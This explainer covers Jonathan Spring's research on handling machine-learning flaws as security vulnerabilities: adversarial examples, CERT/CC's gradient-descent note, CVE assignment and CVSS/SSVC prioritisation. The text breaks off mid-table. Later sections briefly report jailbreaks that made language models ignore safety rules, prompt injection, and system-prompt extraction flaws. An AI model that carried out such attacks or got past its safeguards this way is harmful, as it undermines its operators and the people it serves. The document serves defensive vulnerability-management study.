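# Jonathan Spring on machine-learning flaws as security vulnerabilities

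## Who is Jonathan Spring, and how can a machine-learning model have a security vulnerability?

Jonathan Spring is a computer-security researcher who studies how people find, report, rank and fix vulnerabilities. Since 2020 he and various co-authors have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) is software, and that security teams should handle its flaws through the practices they already use for other software. Lai and Spring put this most bluntly in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, an August 2023 post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA): "AI is a type of software system." Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) had been more tentative in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*. They thought some security problems in machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program infers patterns from data, might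 require a new paradigm of vulnerability management, of system development, or of both.

Spring holds a doctorate in computer science from University College London. He joined the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in 2009, according to the biography posted with *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, and worked in its CERT division, whose Coordination Center (CERT/CC) takes in reports of software flaws and helps makers and users deal with them. He was still at CERT in July 2022, when he helped organise a workshop on AI vulnerabilities. He had moved to CISA by April 2023, when *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, was published with the workshop's results. He was senior technical advisor when he and Christine Lai signed the post that Edwards (2023) covered on 21 August of that year in *CISA’s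 Christine Lai, Jonathan Spring*; CISA's biography page, *Dr. Jonathan “Jono” Spring*, adds "for Security at Scale" to the title. He signed *AI Red Teaming* (Spring and Bawa) as deputy chief AI officer; Baksh (2024), in *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for ‘red-teaming’ AI*, dates that post to 26 November 2024. He was still at CISA on 19 May 2025, in its Cybersecurity Division, according to the title page of *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025).

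### What counts as a vulnerability

Spring and colleagues adopt the CERT/CC definition of a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. This is wider than the everyday meaning of a mistake in the code. A leak of bank customers' balances counts even if the bank never wrote down that strangers may not read them. The cause can be a bug, but it can also be a design decision, a configuration setting, an unexpected interaction between two systems, or a change in the world around them. The paper illustrates the last of these with an example from Allen Householder, one of its four authors, that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before aeroplanes were invented. Similarly, a program that recognises road signs had no vulnerability to stickers until somebody put it in a self-driving car.

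The argument about machine learning depends on this breadth. A trained model can have a vulnerability even if a programmer would find nothing wrong with its code, as long as an attacker can make it violate a policy that somebody relies on. This leaves some vagueness about what the policy is. Musser and colleagues mention a person who puts on sunglasses, which makes them harder for a face-recognition system to identify. Whether that is an attack or ordinary behaviour depends on expectations that the system's owner may never have spelled out.

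Vulnerability management means dealing with such flaws. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international body, divides it into six services, and Spring and colleagues organise their paper around them. Discovery is the search for flaws, whether by a company's own testers or by outsiders. Report intake is receiving and sorting the finders' reports. In analysis, a security team confirms that a flaw is real and works out its cause and reach. Coordination brings together the finder, the maker and anyone else whose product shares the flaw so that they can prepare a fix or a workaround, usually before the flaw is public. Disclosure is the public announcement of the flaw. Response is what the people who run the affected systems then do about it.

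Operators can respond by remediation or by mitigation. Remediation removes the flaw, either by installing a patch that replaces the vulnerable code or by retiring the system. Mitigation leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful, for instance by filtering the traffic that reaches the program or moving the machine to a separate part of the network. With conventional software, the goal is normally a patch. Musser and colleagues expect the balance to shift towards mitigation for AI, because patching a model may mean retraining it at considerable expense, and the retrained model may perform worse on non-malicious inputs. Sometimes no patch is feasible. Operators will then be more likely to keep running systems with flaws they know about.

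### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defences against them. Spring and colleagues, following a literature review by Biggio and Roli, date the field's earliest published attacks to 2004. Some attackers tamper with the data a model learns from, which researchers call poisoning. An adversarial example requires less, because the attacker changes only the input to the trained model.

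An illustration with invented numbers shows why a slight alteration can be enough. A linear classifier takes 10,000 inputs, say the brightness of each pixel in a 100-by-100 grey image on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} w_i x_i + b$$

If the score $s$ is positive the classifier answers "cat", and otherwise "dog". Suppose that the average absolute weight is 0.01, so that no single pixel matters much. An attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change pushes the score down a tiny amount, and all the pushes go the same way:

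$$0.02 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 2$$

A cat image that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5, so the classifier labels it a dog, even though no pixel's value has changed by more than 2% of its range.

Random noise of the same size would barely change the score. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and the attacker raises or lowers each pixel at random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth as far as in the deliberate attack. A classifier can therefore do very well in tests on noisy images and still fail against an attacker who chooses the direction of each change.

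An attacker needs some knowledge of the model to pick the direction. An attacker with full access has the model object, the file that holds the learned parameters, and can read the sign of each weight from it. An attacker with query access can only send inputs and watch the outputs. Spring and colleagues report that these attacks are also readily feasible, and that in special cases an attacker can rebuild the whole model, to machine precision, from well-chosen queries. Unlike the linear classifier, a neural network stacks many weighted sums with non-linear steps between them, so the worst direction differs from one input to the next. An attacker with full access can compute it as the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input.

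### CERT/CC's vulnerability note VU#425163

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC described this flaw in a vulnerability note, the type of public advisory it uses for software flaws. Note VU#425163, by Householder, Spring, Nathan VanHoudnos and Oren Wright, warns that an attacker who can influence the inputs to a model trained by gradient descent can force arbitrary misclassifications. Such notes usually concern a product, but this one concerns an algorithm and has no CVE identifier, the standard public label for a vulnerability. The nearest precedents come from cryptography. When cryptanalysts found weaknesses in the DES cipher in the early 1990s, every protocol that used DES inherited them, as did every implementation of those protocols.

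The formal part of the note starts from what training is supposed to achieve. Let $x$ be a feature vector, the list of numbers that describes one input, and let $y$ be its class label. Let $f(\theta, x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, and let $L$ be a loss function, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The aim is to find the parameters with the smallest expected loss, that is, the smallest average over the inputs and labels that the world supplies:

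$$\theta_\star = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, L\big(f(\theta, x),\, y\big)$$

(This formula has "arg min" where the note has "min", because $\theta_\star$ is a set of parameters, not a loss.) For a neural network, finding the true minimum often takes an impractical amount of computation. Stochastic gradient descent instead finds a good approximation, $\hat\theta$. It measures the loss on a small random batch of examples, slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces that loss fastest, and repeats. The result, $f(\hat\theta, \cdot)$, is the fitted network.

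CERT/CC then claims that, for an input $x$ that the fitted network labels $y$, it is possible to find another input $x'$ that differs from $x$ by less than "some arbitrary" $\epsilon$ but receives an arbitrarily different label $y'$. The formula suggests why a well-trained network might be vulnerable to this. Expected loss is an average over inputs that occur in practice, and an image in which ten thousand pixels have each shifted in the worst direction almost never occurs by accident. The average can therefore be very small even when the loss at $x'$ is very large.

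As a statement about every $\epsilon$, however small, the claim cannot be right. Standard neural networks compute continuous functions, so a small enough change in the input produces only a small change in the score for each label. Suppose that at $x$ the score for $y$ leads the runner-up by some margin $m > 0$, which is to say that $x$ does not lie on a decision boundary. By continuity there is a distance $\delta$ within which no score moves by as much as $m/2$. Inside that distance $y$ stays in the lead, and for any $\epsilon$ below $\delta$ there is no $x'$ to find. The cat classifier shows the same thing in numbers. A change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel moves its score by at most $100\epsilon$, so an attacker whose limit is 0.01 can take the score from 1.5 down to 0.5 and no further. (A network that gives one and the same answer to everything is a counterexample at any distance, if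 a useless one.)

The remaining claim is empirical and still serious. Musser and colleagues note that researchers have fooled image and voice recognition systems with perturbations that people cannot perceive. This supports the claim that some small changes to the input can fool many real networks. It does not support the note's plain-language version, that the usual kind of network "can always be fooled or manipulated" by an adversary who can interact with it. The CERT/CC definition of a vulnerability does not need the stronger claim. That definition depends on whether somebody can violate a policy, and it sets no limit on how much the input has to change.

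Small distances may be the wrong thing to formalise. In an October 2020 paper, Spring and colleagues, who included three of the note's four authors, criticised the research field for favouring attacks with a mathematical bound on the size of the change. Such bounds make the analysis tractable, but computer permissions tend to be all or nothing, so an attacker who can write to a file can change as much of it as he likes.

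The note's examples fit the formal claim unevenly. In speech recognition, an attacker who can choose the audio clip can also choose what the system transcribes. In face recognition, an attacker can choose the identity the system reports by altering the source photograph or wearing specially made spectacle frames, and this works across many photographs and in different lighting. The third example is Tesla's Autopilot. In March 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab showed, on a closed road course, that stickers on the road could make the car change lanes, and in January 2020 other researchers demonstrated similar attacks with projected images, which could come from a projector on a drone. Spectacle frames and stickers replace part of the scene, so the change is large where it occurs and "small" mainly in the sense that a bystander might think nothing of it. CERT/CC says the attacks take anywhere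 from seconds to weeks of computing on ordinary hardware.

CERT/CC attributes the vulnerability to the use of gradient descent, but this is doubtful, because the linear classifier in the illustration would be just as easy to fool if somebody had set its weights by hand. Musser and colleagues describe attacks on deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, as in some ways elaborations of attacks on older methods. They trace AI vulnerabilities in general to a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. CERT/CC itself recommends a form of training that makes a network significantly harder to attack, even though it normally still uses gradient descent. Since gradient descent can produce both the weaker network and the stronger one, much of the cause probably lies in what it optimises and on which data.

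Mentioning gradient descent does define the scope of the warning. Most people who train neural networks use it, so readers can tell at once whether the note applies to them, and CERT/CC acknowledges that there are other systems and attacks the note doesn't cover. But naming gradient descent as the cause also suggests that replacing it would help. A developer who minimised the same loss on the same data by another method would have little reason to feel safer.

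At the note's last revision, in June 2020, CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended two general measures and advised readers to take both. In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples against their own model and train it on them with the correct labels. A common way to write the new objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y} \max_{\|d\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f(\theta, x + d),\, y\big)$$

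where $d$ is the attacker's change to the input, so that training now penalises the worst input in the neighbourhood of $x$ as well as $x$ itself. This makes attacks harder and guarantees nothing; a sticker, for one, may well fall outside the neighbourhood. Developers should also test the model against known attacks, for which free software libraries such as Cleverhans and Foolbox supply the code. The other measure is defence in depth, the long-standing practice of surrounding a program with further safeguards so that its failure alone does not decide the outcome. CERT/CC considers this particularly important for machine-learning tools that do security work themselves, since a malware detector, for example, receives hostile input as part of its job. It warns against relying on cleaning up the input beforehand or on hiding the gradient from the attacker, because neither works once the attacker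 knows about it.

Adversarial training and defence in depth are mitigations. Three years later, Musser and colleagues still described vulnerabilities in machine-learning algorithms and training processes as widespread and hard to fix. Lai and Spring counted adversarial inputs among the problems that remain after an engineering team adopts the standard security practices.

CERT/CC left the note's vendor section empty and notified no vendors, not even Tesla, explaining that the advisory is generic and describes no specific instance of the problem. Coordination usually begins with the maker of the flawed product, but gradient descent has no maker. Listing the companies that use it would also have been hard, because vendors tend not to disclose which machine-learning algorithms are in their products.

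## Should flaws in machine-learning models receive CVE identifiers?

Many security teams organise their work by CVE identifier, so a flaw without one, such as the flaw in CERT/CC's note on gradient descent, is easy to miss. In October 2020, seven months after the note, Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if machine-learning flaws received identifiers. They considered the question separately for algorithms and trained models. They hoped an identifier would give machine-learning researchers and security staff, who shared little vocabulary, something both could use.

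### What a CVE identifier does

A CVE identifier labels one vulnerability in particular versions of a product. If a scanner detects that a web server runs Apache 2.2.31, a lookup shows that the server has CVE-2017-9788 and needs a newer release. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology runs, requires a CVE identifier for every entry. Spring and colleagues explain that when US government rules required civilian agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually took "known" to mean "in the NVD". An agency could therefore ignore a flaw that had no identifier and still comply.

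Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers. There were about 120 in 2020 and more than 530 by August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Many are software makers that label flaws in their own products. CERT/CC is also a CNA.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of types of flaw, such as buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Two web browsers that each have a buffer overflow get two CVE identifiers, and both records can point to the same CWE entry. A developer can learn from a CWE entry what to avoid, but an operator cannot scan for or patch a type of flaw. By 2020 the catalogue had an entry, CWE-1039, for recognition systems that fail to detect or handle adversarial changes to their input. Spring and colleagues thought at least ten more were needed, because researchers at Microsoft and Harvard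 had listed eleven ways an attacker can make machine learning fail and CWE-1039 covered only one.

Some flaws in machine-learning software clearly fit the CVE system. For example, a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, a library for building models, is an ordinary coding mistake and has the identifier CVE-2018-10055. The system is harder to apply when the code is correct but an attacker can still fool the model.

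### An identifier for gradient descent

Spring and colleagues checked whether the then-current CNA rules, version 3.0, would have allowed CERT/CC to give its note a CVE identifier. CERT/CC first had to decide whether the flaw was a vulnerability, which it could do under the rules on any of three grounds.

Under rule 7.1.1, an issue counted as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one, but gradient descent has no owner. MD5, an algorithm that computes short fingerprints of files, has an identifier (CVE-2004-2761), and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which published its specification, can stand in for a vendor. The closest equivalent for gradient descent would be the researchers who described the basic method for neural networks in the late 1980s, and nobody expects them to maintain it.

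Rule 7.1.2 covered issues that violate a product's security policy. Spring and colleagues suggest that acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives might amount to such a policy, which an attacker violates by supplying inputs that would otherwise be rare. This reading is strained when applied to an algorithm, because the people who deploy a particular model decide how many errors to accept. Under Rule 7.1.3, which was more permissive, a CNA could count any newly reported vulnerability with a negative impact, and some products trained by gradient descent would very likely suffer one. Spring and colleagues base their argument on these two rules and on the discretion that every CNA had.

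The next question was how many identifiers to assign. Rule 7.2.5 dealt with flaws that products inherit from a shared function or specification:

- If there is a secure way to implement the function, each product that fails to do so gets its own identifier (7.2.5.a).
- If there is no secure way, a single identifier covers them all (7.2.5.b).
- If the CNA cannot tell, it assigns several (7.2.5.c).

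Floating-point arithmetic, which computers use to approximate fractions, falls under 7.2.5.a because programmers know how to avoid the known errors it produces. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so the authors applied 7.2.5.b and arrived at one identifier.

That step is open to doubt, because a model that only receives trusted inputs is arguably a secure use of gradient descent. In that case 7.2.5.a would apply, and each exposed product would need its own identifier. But the MD5 precedent supports using a single identifier, since MD5 has only one even though it works well for detecting accidental damage to a file.

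The remaining rules were easy to satisfy. The flaw fell within CERT/CC's scope as a coordinator of vulnerabilities, the note was public, no identifier existed, and gradient descent is available to anyone. Rule 7.4.8 required CNAs to consider only the rules. The authors conclude that the note seems to deserve an identifier under a literal reading of those rules.

Several people at CERT/CC disagreed when the authors discussed this with the analyst staff, and thought the flaw belonged in a catalogue of weaknesses such as CWE. One recurring concern was that an algorithm has no vendor to take responsibility for it. Another was that attackers can reach some models much more easily than others, so a product that uses gradient descent isn't necessarily exploitable. They also pointed out that many organisations require staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier, but the only known response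 to this flaw was defence in depth.

The worry about mandates is a good reason to change the rules, but rule 7.4.8 barred a CNA from taking it into account. The worry may also be overstated, because Spring and colleagues expected that no simple scan would detect a vulnerable algorithm, so operators would have to annotate their equipment lists by hand. They considered it possible that the identifier would never be recorded for any deployed system, in which case it would not force anyone to fix an unfixable flaw but would also provide no useful information. They left open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

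### An identifier for a trained model

A trained model looks more like a product than an algorithm does, because it is a file with a version that people may use for years. To see how an identifier would work, Spring and colleagues considered a hypothetical entry, "CVE-tee", based on a T-shirt that other researchers had printed with an adversarial pattern. The pattern kept two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, from recognising the wearer as a person. Both detectors were trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled images. The T-shirt's designers did not specify which model files they had attacked, but Spring and colleagues judged that at least two downloadable ones were vulnerable.

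Tracking the affected files would be hard even in this case. Faster R-CNN first appeared in MATLAB in 2015, its creators later released a Python version, and other programmers rebuilt it in several machine-learning frameworks. Some of the resulting models might be similar enough to share an identifier. Spring and colleagues also leave open whether a CVE identifier might sometimes belong to the training data or to the framework that built the model.

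In return, the advice to operators could be more specific. For gradient descent in general, CERT/CC could only tell people to change the environment, the sensor or the software around the model. For CVE-tee, it could suggest that a site require uniforms and have people enforce the rule. It could also suggest infrared cameras with a detector trained on infrared images, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. But much of this precision comes from naming the attack. A uniform rule would help with any detector the shirt can fool, whichever model file it uses.

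Researchers who saw a CVE identifier as a mark against their work might stop releasing their code and models, especially since nobody could tell them which line of code to change. Spring and colleagues answer that security teams, with some help from regulation, have already built trust with another wary industry, the makers of medical devices. They also mention OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2 in stages over six months as an attempt at coordinated disclosure. That precedent is weaker because OpenAI was holding back its own model rather than waiting for someone else to fix a flaw.

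Apple may already have done what the thought experiment describes. CVE-2019-8760 concerns Face ID, the face-recognition lock on its devices, and Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple gave no details, so it is unclear how much of the flaw was in a model. If the flaw was in a model, the case suggests that an identifier works well when a model has an owner who can replace it. Musser and colleagues did not count this entry when they wrote that, as of September 2022, they knew of only one NVD entry about a vulnerability in a machine-learning model. That entry concerned Proofpoint's email filter, which an attacker could bypass by first extracting a copy of the spam-detection model.

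### Publishing without notice

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the maker learns of a flaw before the public does. Researchers who attack machine-learning systems tend to publish without warning, which Spring and colleagues call "zero notification". An attack on a widely used algorithm could appear online and get an identifier overnight, leaving operators with a known vulnerability and no fix to install. Spring and colleagues thought a conflict between these norms almost certain and did not predict which side would yield. Assigning identifiers to models instead of algorithms would not help, because academics would face the same pressure to publish quickly.

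Participants in the July 2022 workshop behind the report by Musser and colleagues pointed out that CVD normally keeps a flaw secret until a patch is ready, but many AI flaws may never have one. Several also felt that AI vulnerabilities attract unusual attention, which gives companies a strong incentive to hide them and perhaps not to look for them.

Advance notice can still help if the vendor uses the time to develop a mitigation. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes prompts that get language models to ignore their safety rules. CERT/CC told five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 6 March 2025 and published the note on 25 April, by which time some vendors had changed their services. However, a finder working alone may have nobody to tell. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), only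 64% of 264 AI vendors had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

### How many identifiers?

Spring and colleagues forecast no more than several hundred identifiers a year for model objects, compared with the roughly 20,000 that CNAs assigned in 2019. They also write that all trained models are vulnerable to an attacker who knows the defences, and infer that every machine-learning system would be released with open CVE identifiers.

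These two statements are hard to reconcile. Hugging Face, a public repository of models, passed one million models in September 2024 and has grown since. Many of these are copies or slight variations that could share an identifier. But even if 99.9% of the models needed no identifier of their own, a million models would still require a thousand identifiers.

The forecast makes more sense if CNAs wait for somebody to demonstrate an attack on a named model. Spring and colleagues cite a list of more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples since 2014, or about 300 a year. If each paper led to one identifier, the total would be several hundred. Most vulnerable models would then have no identifier, and an operator could not take a missing one as a sign of safety. (The same is true of ordinary software, though fewer people would claim that all of it has the same flaw.)

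CNAs have assigned fewer. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. About 1.05% were conventional flaws in the AI supply chain, and 0.52% (roughly 670 entries, or fewer than 150 a year) involved adversarial attacks on AI. These counts depend on what people report and what CNAs accept, so they are a poor measure of how many models an attacker could fool.

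### CISA's sentence of August 2023

The 2020 paper makes no strong recommendation for or against identifiers. In a post three years later, Lai and Spring wrote that the people who build AI "must institute vulnerability identifiers", and gave CVE identifiers as an example. The post seems to reflect a change of mind, though it does not specify whether the identifiers are for algorithms, trained models or the software around them.

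The surrounding text mostly suggests that Lai and Spring meant flaws in the software. In the sentence just before, they ask that programs that process model files guard against malicious code and use memory-safe languages. They mention adversarial inputs only in the next paragraph, as a separate problem. If they did mean conventional flaws, the post is consistent with the 2020 paper, which raised no objection to identifiers for mistakes in TensorFlow. But in the following sentence, they ask that models and their data appear in software bills of materials, the lists of components in a product. Such a list is most useful if readers can look up each component's vulnerabilities, which suggests identifiers for models too.

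In *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?*, a podcast episode from later that year, StackAware took the sentence to be about models and called it "a pretty bad recommendation", arguing that CVE entries already create a lot of noise and that AI systems are non-deterministic. The noise objection is fair if every model would qualify. The non-determinism objection is weaker, since an attack still counts as one if it works only one time in five.

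The evidence that Spring changed his view is therefore weak. The post is firmer in tone than the paper, but it has a different co-author and an agency's backing. It also mentions CVE only as an example, so it doesn't rule out another scheme.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The CVE Program has also found the question difficult. It formed an AI Working Group in August 2024, according to *No CVE No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran. In January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) reported that a survey on CVE assignment had produced "surprisingly mixed results" and the group was still clarifying terms such as "model" and "system". By October the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record its view that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

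The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, do not exclude models or single them out. Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs from deciding whether to assign an identifier solely on the basis that a product uses AI or machine learning. The programme's definition of a vulnerability now incorporates CERT/CC's definition. CNAs should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists (4.2.7), and should lean towards assigning one when they cannot decide (4.4.3). Rule 4.2.14 keeps the logic of the old rule 7.2.5.

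Under these rules, the lack of a fix does not prevent gradient descent from receiving a CVE identifier. The lack of an owner is a bigger obstacle, because a CVE record must name at least one affected product. Rule 4.1.6 also makes many machine-learning flaws less likely to qualify. Under it, CNAs should not normally treat getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The Proofpoint entry might therefore not qualify today.

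NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also releases models and so has an interest in the outcome, would give almost no models CVE identifiers. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a model to a database that answers a malicious query as designed, and blames the application that let the query through. This argument is not enough, since a design decision can be a vulnerability under CERT/CC's definition. NVIDIA argues more convincingly that an identifier should help users find and fix a particular flaw, which a notice that one model is open to adversarial inputs does not do, because all models are. It allows one possible exception, for a model that somebody has deliberately poisoned during training, since users can identify and replace that particular file.

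Most of the well-known recent identifiers belong to applications. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* lists 2025 entries for Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor. The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-32711, let an attacker extract data without the user clicking anything. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogue has also gained an entry for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a developer's instructions to a language model. That entry, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, had 29 CVE entries attached by mid-November 2026. One of them, for a program called DeepSeek-Reasonix, identifies the faulty function, the affected versions and the version that fixes it, as a record for any other program would.

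CNAs do not yet treat similar flaws consistently. CERT/CC's *The Librarian does not secure its interface* (2026) describes an AI assistant whose web-fetching tool let users reach the company's internal systems. CERT/CC gave CVE identifiers to four of the flaws, but only its own tracking numbers to two others, which let users extract the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions to the model). The vendor had said it did not regard the prompt as secret. In November 2026 another CNA, the security firm VulnCheck, assigned CVE-2026-126767 to a product called OpsTree REMS because users could extract its system prompt. The two vendors may have had different security policies, which would justify the different decisions, or the CNAs may have judged the flaws differently, as the rules allow.

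The 2025 jailbreak note is the closest successor to the one on gradient descent. Nearly identical prompts worked on services from several companies, and CERT/CC called this a systemic weakness. DeepSeek replied that the problem was a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". CERT/CC listed DeepSeek as not affected by one of the two jailbreaks. It published the note under its own number and listed no CVE identifier.

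## How should defenders decide which vulnerabilities to fix first?

Security teams know of more vulnerabilities than they can fix, so they have to rank them. Mell and Spring cite one study in which attackers had exploited about 5% of vulnerabilities and another in which companies fixed about 16% of theirs each month. Fixing 16% would be enough if it reliably included the exploited 5%, but nobody can accurately measure whether it does. Many teams start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10.

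### Scoring the gradient-descent flaw

In their 2020 paper, Spring and colleagues tried to score CERT/CC's gradient-descent flaw under CVSS version 3.1. Analysts are supposed to score the "reasonable worst case", so Spring and colleagues based their answers on plausible bad scenarios. The attacker can work over a network, can automate the attack (low complexity), and needs neither an account nor any action by a user. They marked the "scope" as changed because a successful attack on the model can change the behaviour of the car or robot that uses it. They rated the impact on integrity as high because the attacker corrupts the output, the impact on availability as high because a car could crash, and the impact on confidentiality as none.

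The paper gives the resulting score without the arithmetic. CVSS 3.1 converts each answer into a fixed number, and a high impact counts as 0.56. The three impacts combine as

$$1 - (1-0)(1-0.56)(1-0.56) = 0.8064$$

The formula for a changed scope then gives

$$\text{Impact} = 7.52\,(0.8064 - 0.029) - 3.25\,(0.8064 - 0.02)^{15} \approx 5.76$$

The values for network access, low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85:

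$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.89$$

The base score is 1.08 times the sum of the two, or about 10.4, which CVSS caps at 10.0.

Spring and colleagues thought this score was probably unreasonable, or at least out of line with the scores of other vulnerabilities. They accepted that the flaw might be that bad, but they suspected the problem was CVSS, because people who work with industrial control systems, medical devices and robots had already complained that it did not suit their work. They expected most flaws in trained models to score above 9.0 as well, which CVSS labels "critical".

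Part of the problem is that the 10.0 rates an algorithm instead of a product. It combines the worst features of different cases, and possibly no real product has them all. An easy remote attack is plausible for an online service, but a crash requires a car, and in the Tesla demonstration somebody had to put stickers on a road, a kind of access that CVSS has no option for. If an analyst picks "physical" access and changes nothing else, the score drops to 7.3, while "adjacent network" gives 9.3. A spam filter that lets through an unwanted message, with a low impact on integrity, an unchanged scope and no other harm, scores 5.3.

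### From scores to decisions

In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) had already proposed an alternative, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which outputs an action instead of a number. They objected that CVSS measures severity and gives no clear advice on what to do about it, although some organisations convert its scores directly into decisions. The designers of CVSS meant scores to be accurate to within 0.5 points, so Spring and colleagues estimated that a score of 8.9 is about 60% likely to be "high" and 40% likely to be "critical". Professionals in a study they cite made errors of around 1.5 to 2.5 points, enough to blur the whole "medium" band from 4.0 to 6.9.

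In the second version of *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) added that the group behind CVSS had never justified its formula formally or empirically. They also cited evidence that a high score does not predict which flaws attackers will commonly exploit.

An SSVC analyst works through a decision tree. At each branching point, the analyst answers a question, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, by picking one of a few described values. The last branch ends in a priority. SSVC's designers, writing in 2019, wanted a method with qualitative inputs and outputs that an interested non-expert could follow. They ruled out statistical regression and most machine learning, and chose small decision trees as adequate, without claiming they were the best option.

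Organisations need different decision trees depending on what they have to decide. The 2019 report has one for developers, who decide whether to write a patch, and one for "appliers", who decide whether to install it or protect themselves another way. Both trees end in one of four priorities: defer, scheduled, out-of-band (ahead of the normal cycle) or immediate. Spring and his co-authors first drafted separate trees for different sectors, but replaced them with a safety question in every tree. Version 2 renamed the two groups suppliers and deployers, and added trees for coordinators such as CERT/CC, who decide which reports to take on and what to publish.

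Spring and colleagues work through the example of a Medtronic insulin pump that an attacker could trick into delivering insulin by recording and replaying its radio commands. They found no ready-made attack code, but ordinary network tools could carry out the attack, so they rated exploitation as "proof of concept". They rated exposure as small because the attacker would nearly always have to be close to the patient. An attack would make an essential function of the hospital fail, and patients could die unless someone treated them in time. These answers lead to the decision "out-of-band".

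### Do analysts agree?

The 2019 report includes a small pilot test. Six analysts assessed nine vulnerabilities, three each from safety-critical systems, regulated systems and general computing, once as developer and once as applier. They all had the same fact sheets. They worked alone, then met to discuss their differences and could amend their answers. The authors measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

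$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of analysts and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Full agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

| Judgement | κ |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.807 |
| Technical impact | 0.679 |
| Exposure | 0.480 |
| Value to the developer's portfolio | 0.257 |
| Mission impact | 0.146 |
| Safety impact | 0.116 |
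| Applier's result | 0.295 |
| Developer's result | 0.226 |

The analysts mostly agreed about the flaw itself but much less about its consequences. That is a problem for machine learning, where the same kind of flaw can be a nuisance in one product and lethal in another. The two results at the bottom understate the analysts' agreement because the authors compared whole paths through the tree, so two analysts who reached the same priority by different paths counted as disagreeing.

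Spring and colleagues acknowledge in version 2 that the pilot was narrow. Five of the six analysts had co-written the 2019 report, and all six came from one organisation, which probably inflated the agreement. However, the team made about ten changes after the pilot, including dropping the portfolio question and rewording other definitions, so the figures are for a draft. The CVSS error ranges come from a different kind of study, so the pilot results can't show which method is more consistent.

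Critics can also say that SSVC relies on judgement, and that its authors had no better empirical support for their trees than the CVSS group had for its formula. The authors largely concede this and call the trees hypotheses that need testing. They respond that the judgements are visible, since an analyst records the evidence for each answer and an organisation that dislikes a branch can change it. The judgements behind the CVSS formula, which raises a number to the fifteenth power, are much harder to examine and dispute.

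### CISA's tree

CISA was an early user. Goldstein, in *Transforming the Vulnerability Management Landscape*, traces the first entries in its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), published on 3 November 2021, to the agency's use of SSVC. A year later, CISA (2022) issued a guide to its own tree, for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. It has five decision points:

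- **Exploitation** is "none", "public PoC" (a public proof of concept or a well-known method of attack) or "active" (credible evidence of real attacks).
- **Technical impact** is "total" if the attacker gains full control of the vulnerable component or sees all the information on its system, and otherwise "partial".
- **Automatable** is "yes" if attackers can reliably automate finding a target, preparing the attack, delivering it and triggering it.
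- **Mission prevalence** is "minimal", "support" or "essential", depending on how much the essential functions of those bodies rely on the component.
- **Public well-being impact** is "minimal", "material" (injuries or several bankruptcies, for example) or "irreversible" (several likely deaths, or the probable loss of the physical system).

The analyst merges the last two into one value. It is high if the component is essential or the harm irreversible, low if both answers are minimal, and medium otherwise. The full tree then has 36 paths:

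| Exploitation | Automatable | Technical impact | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
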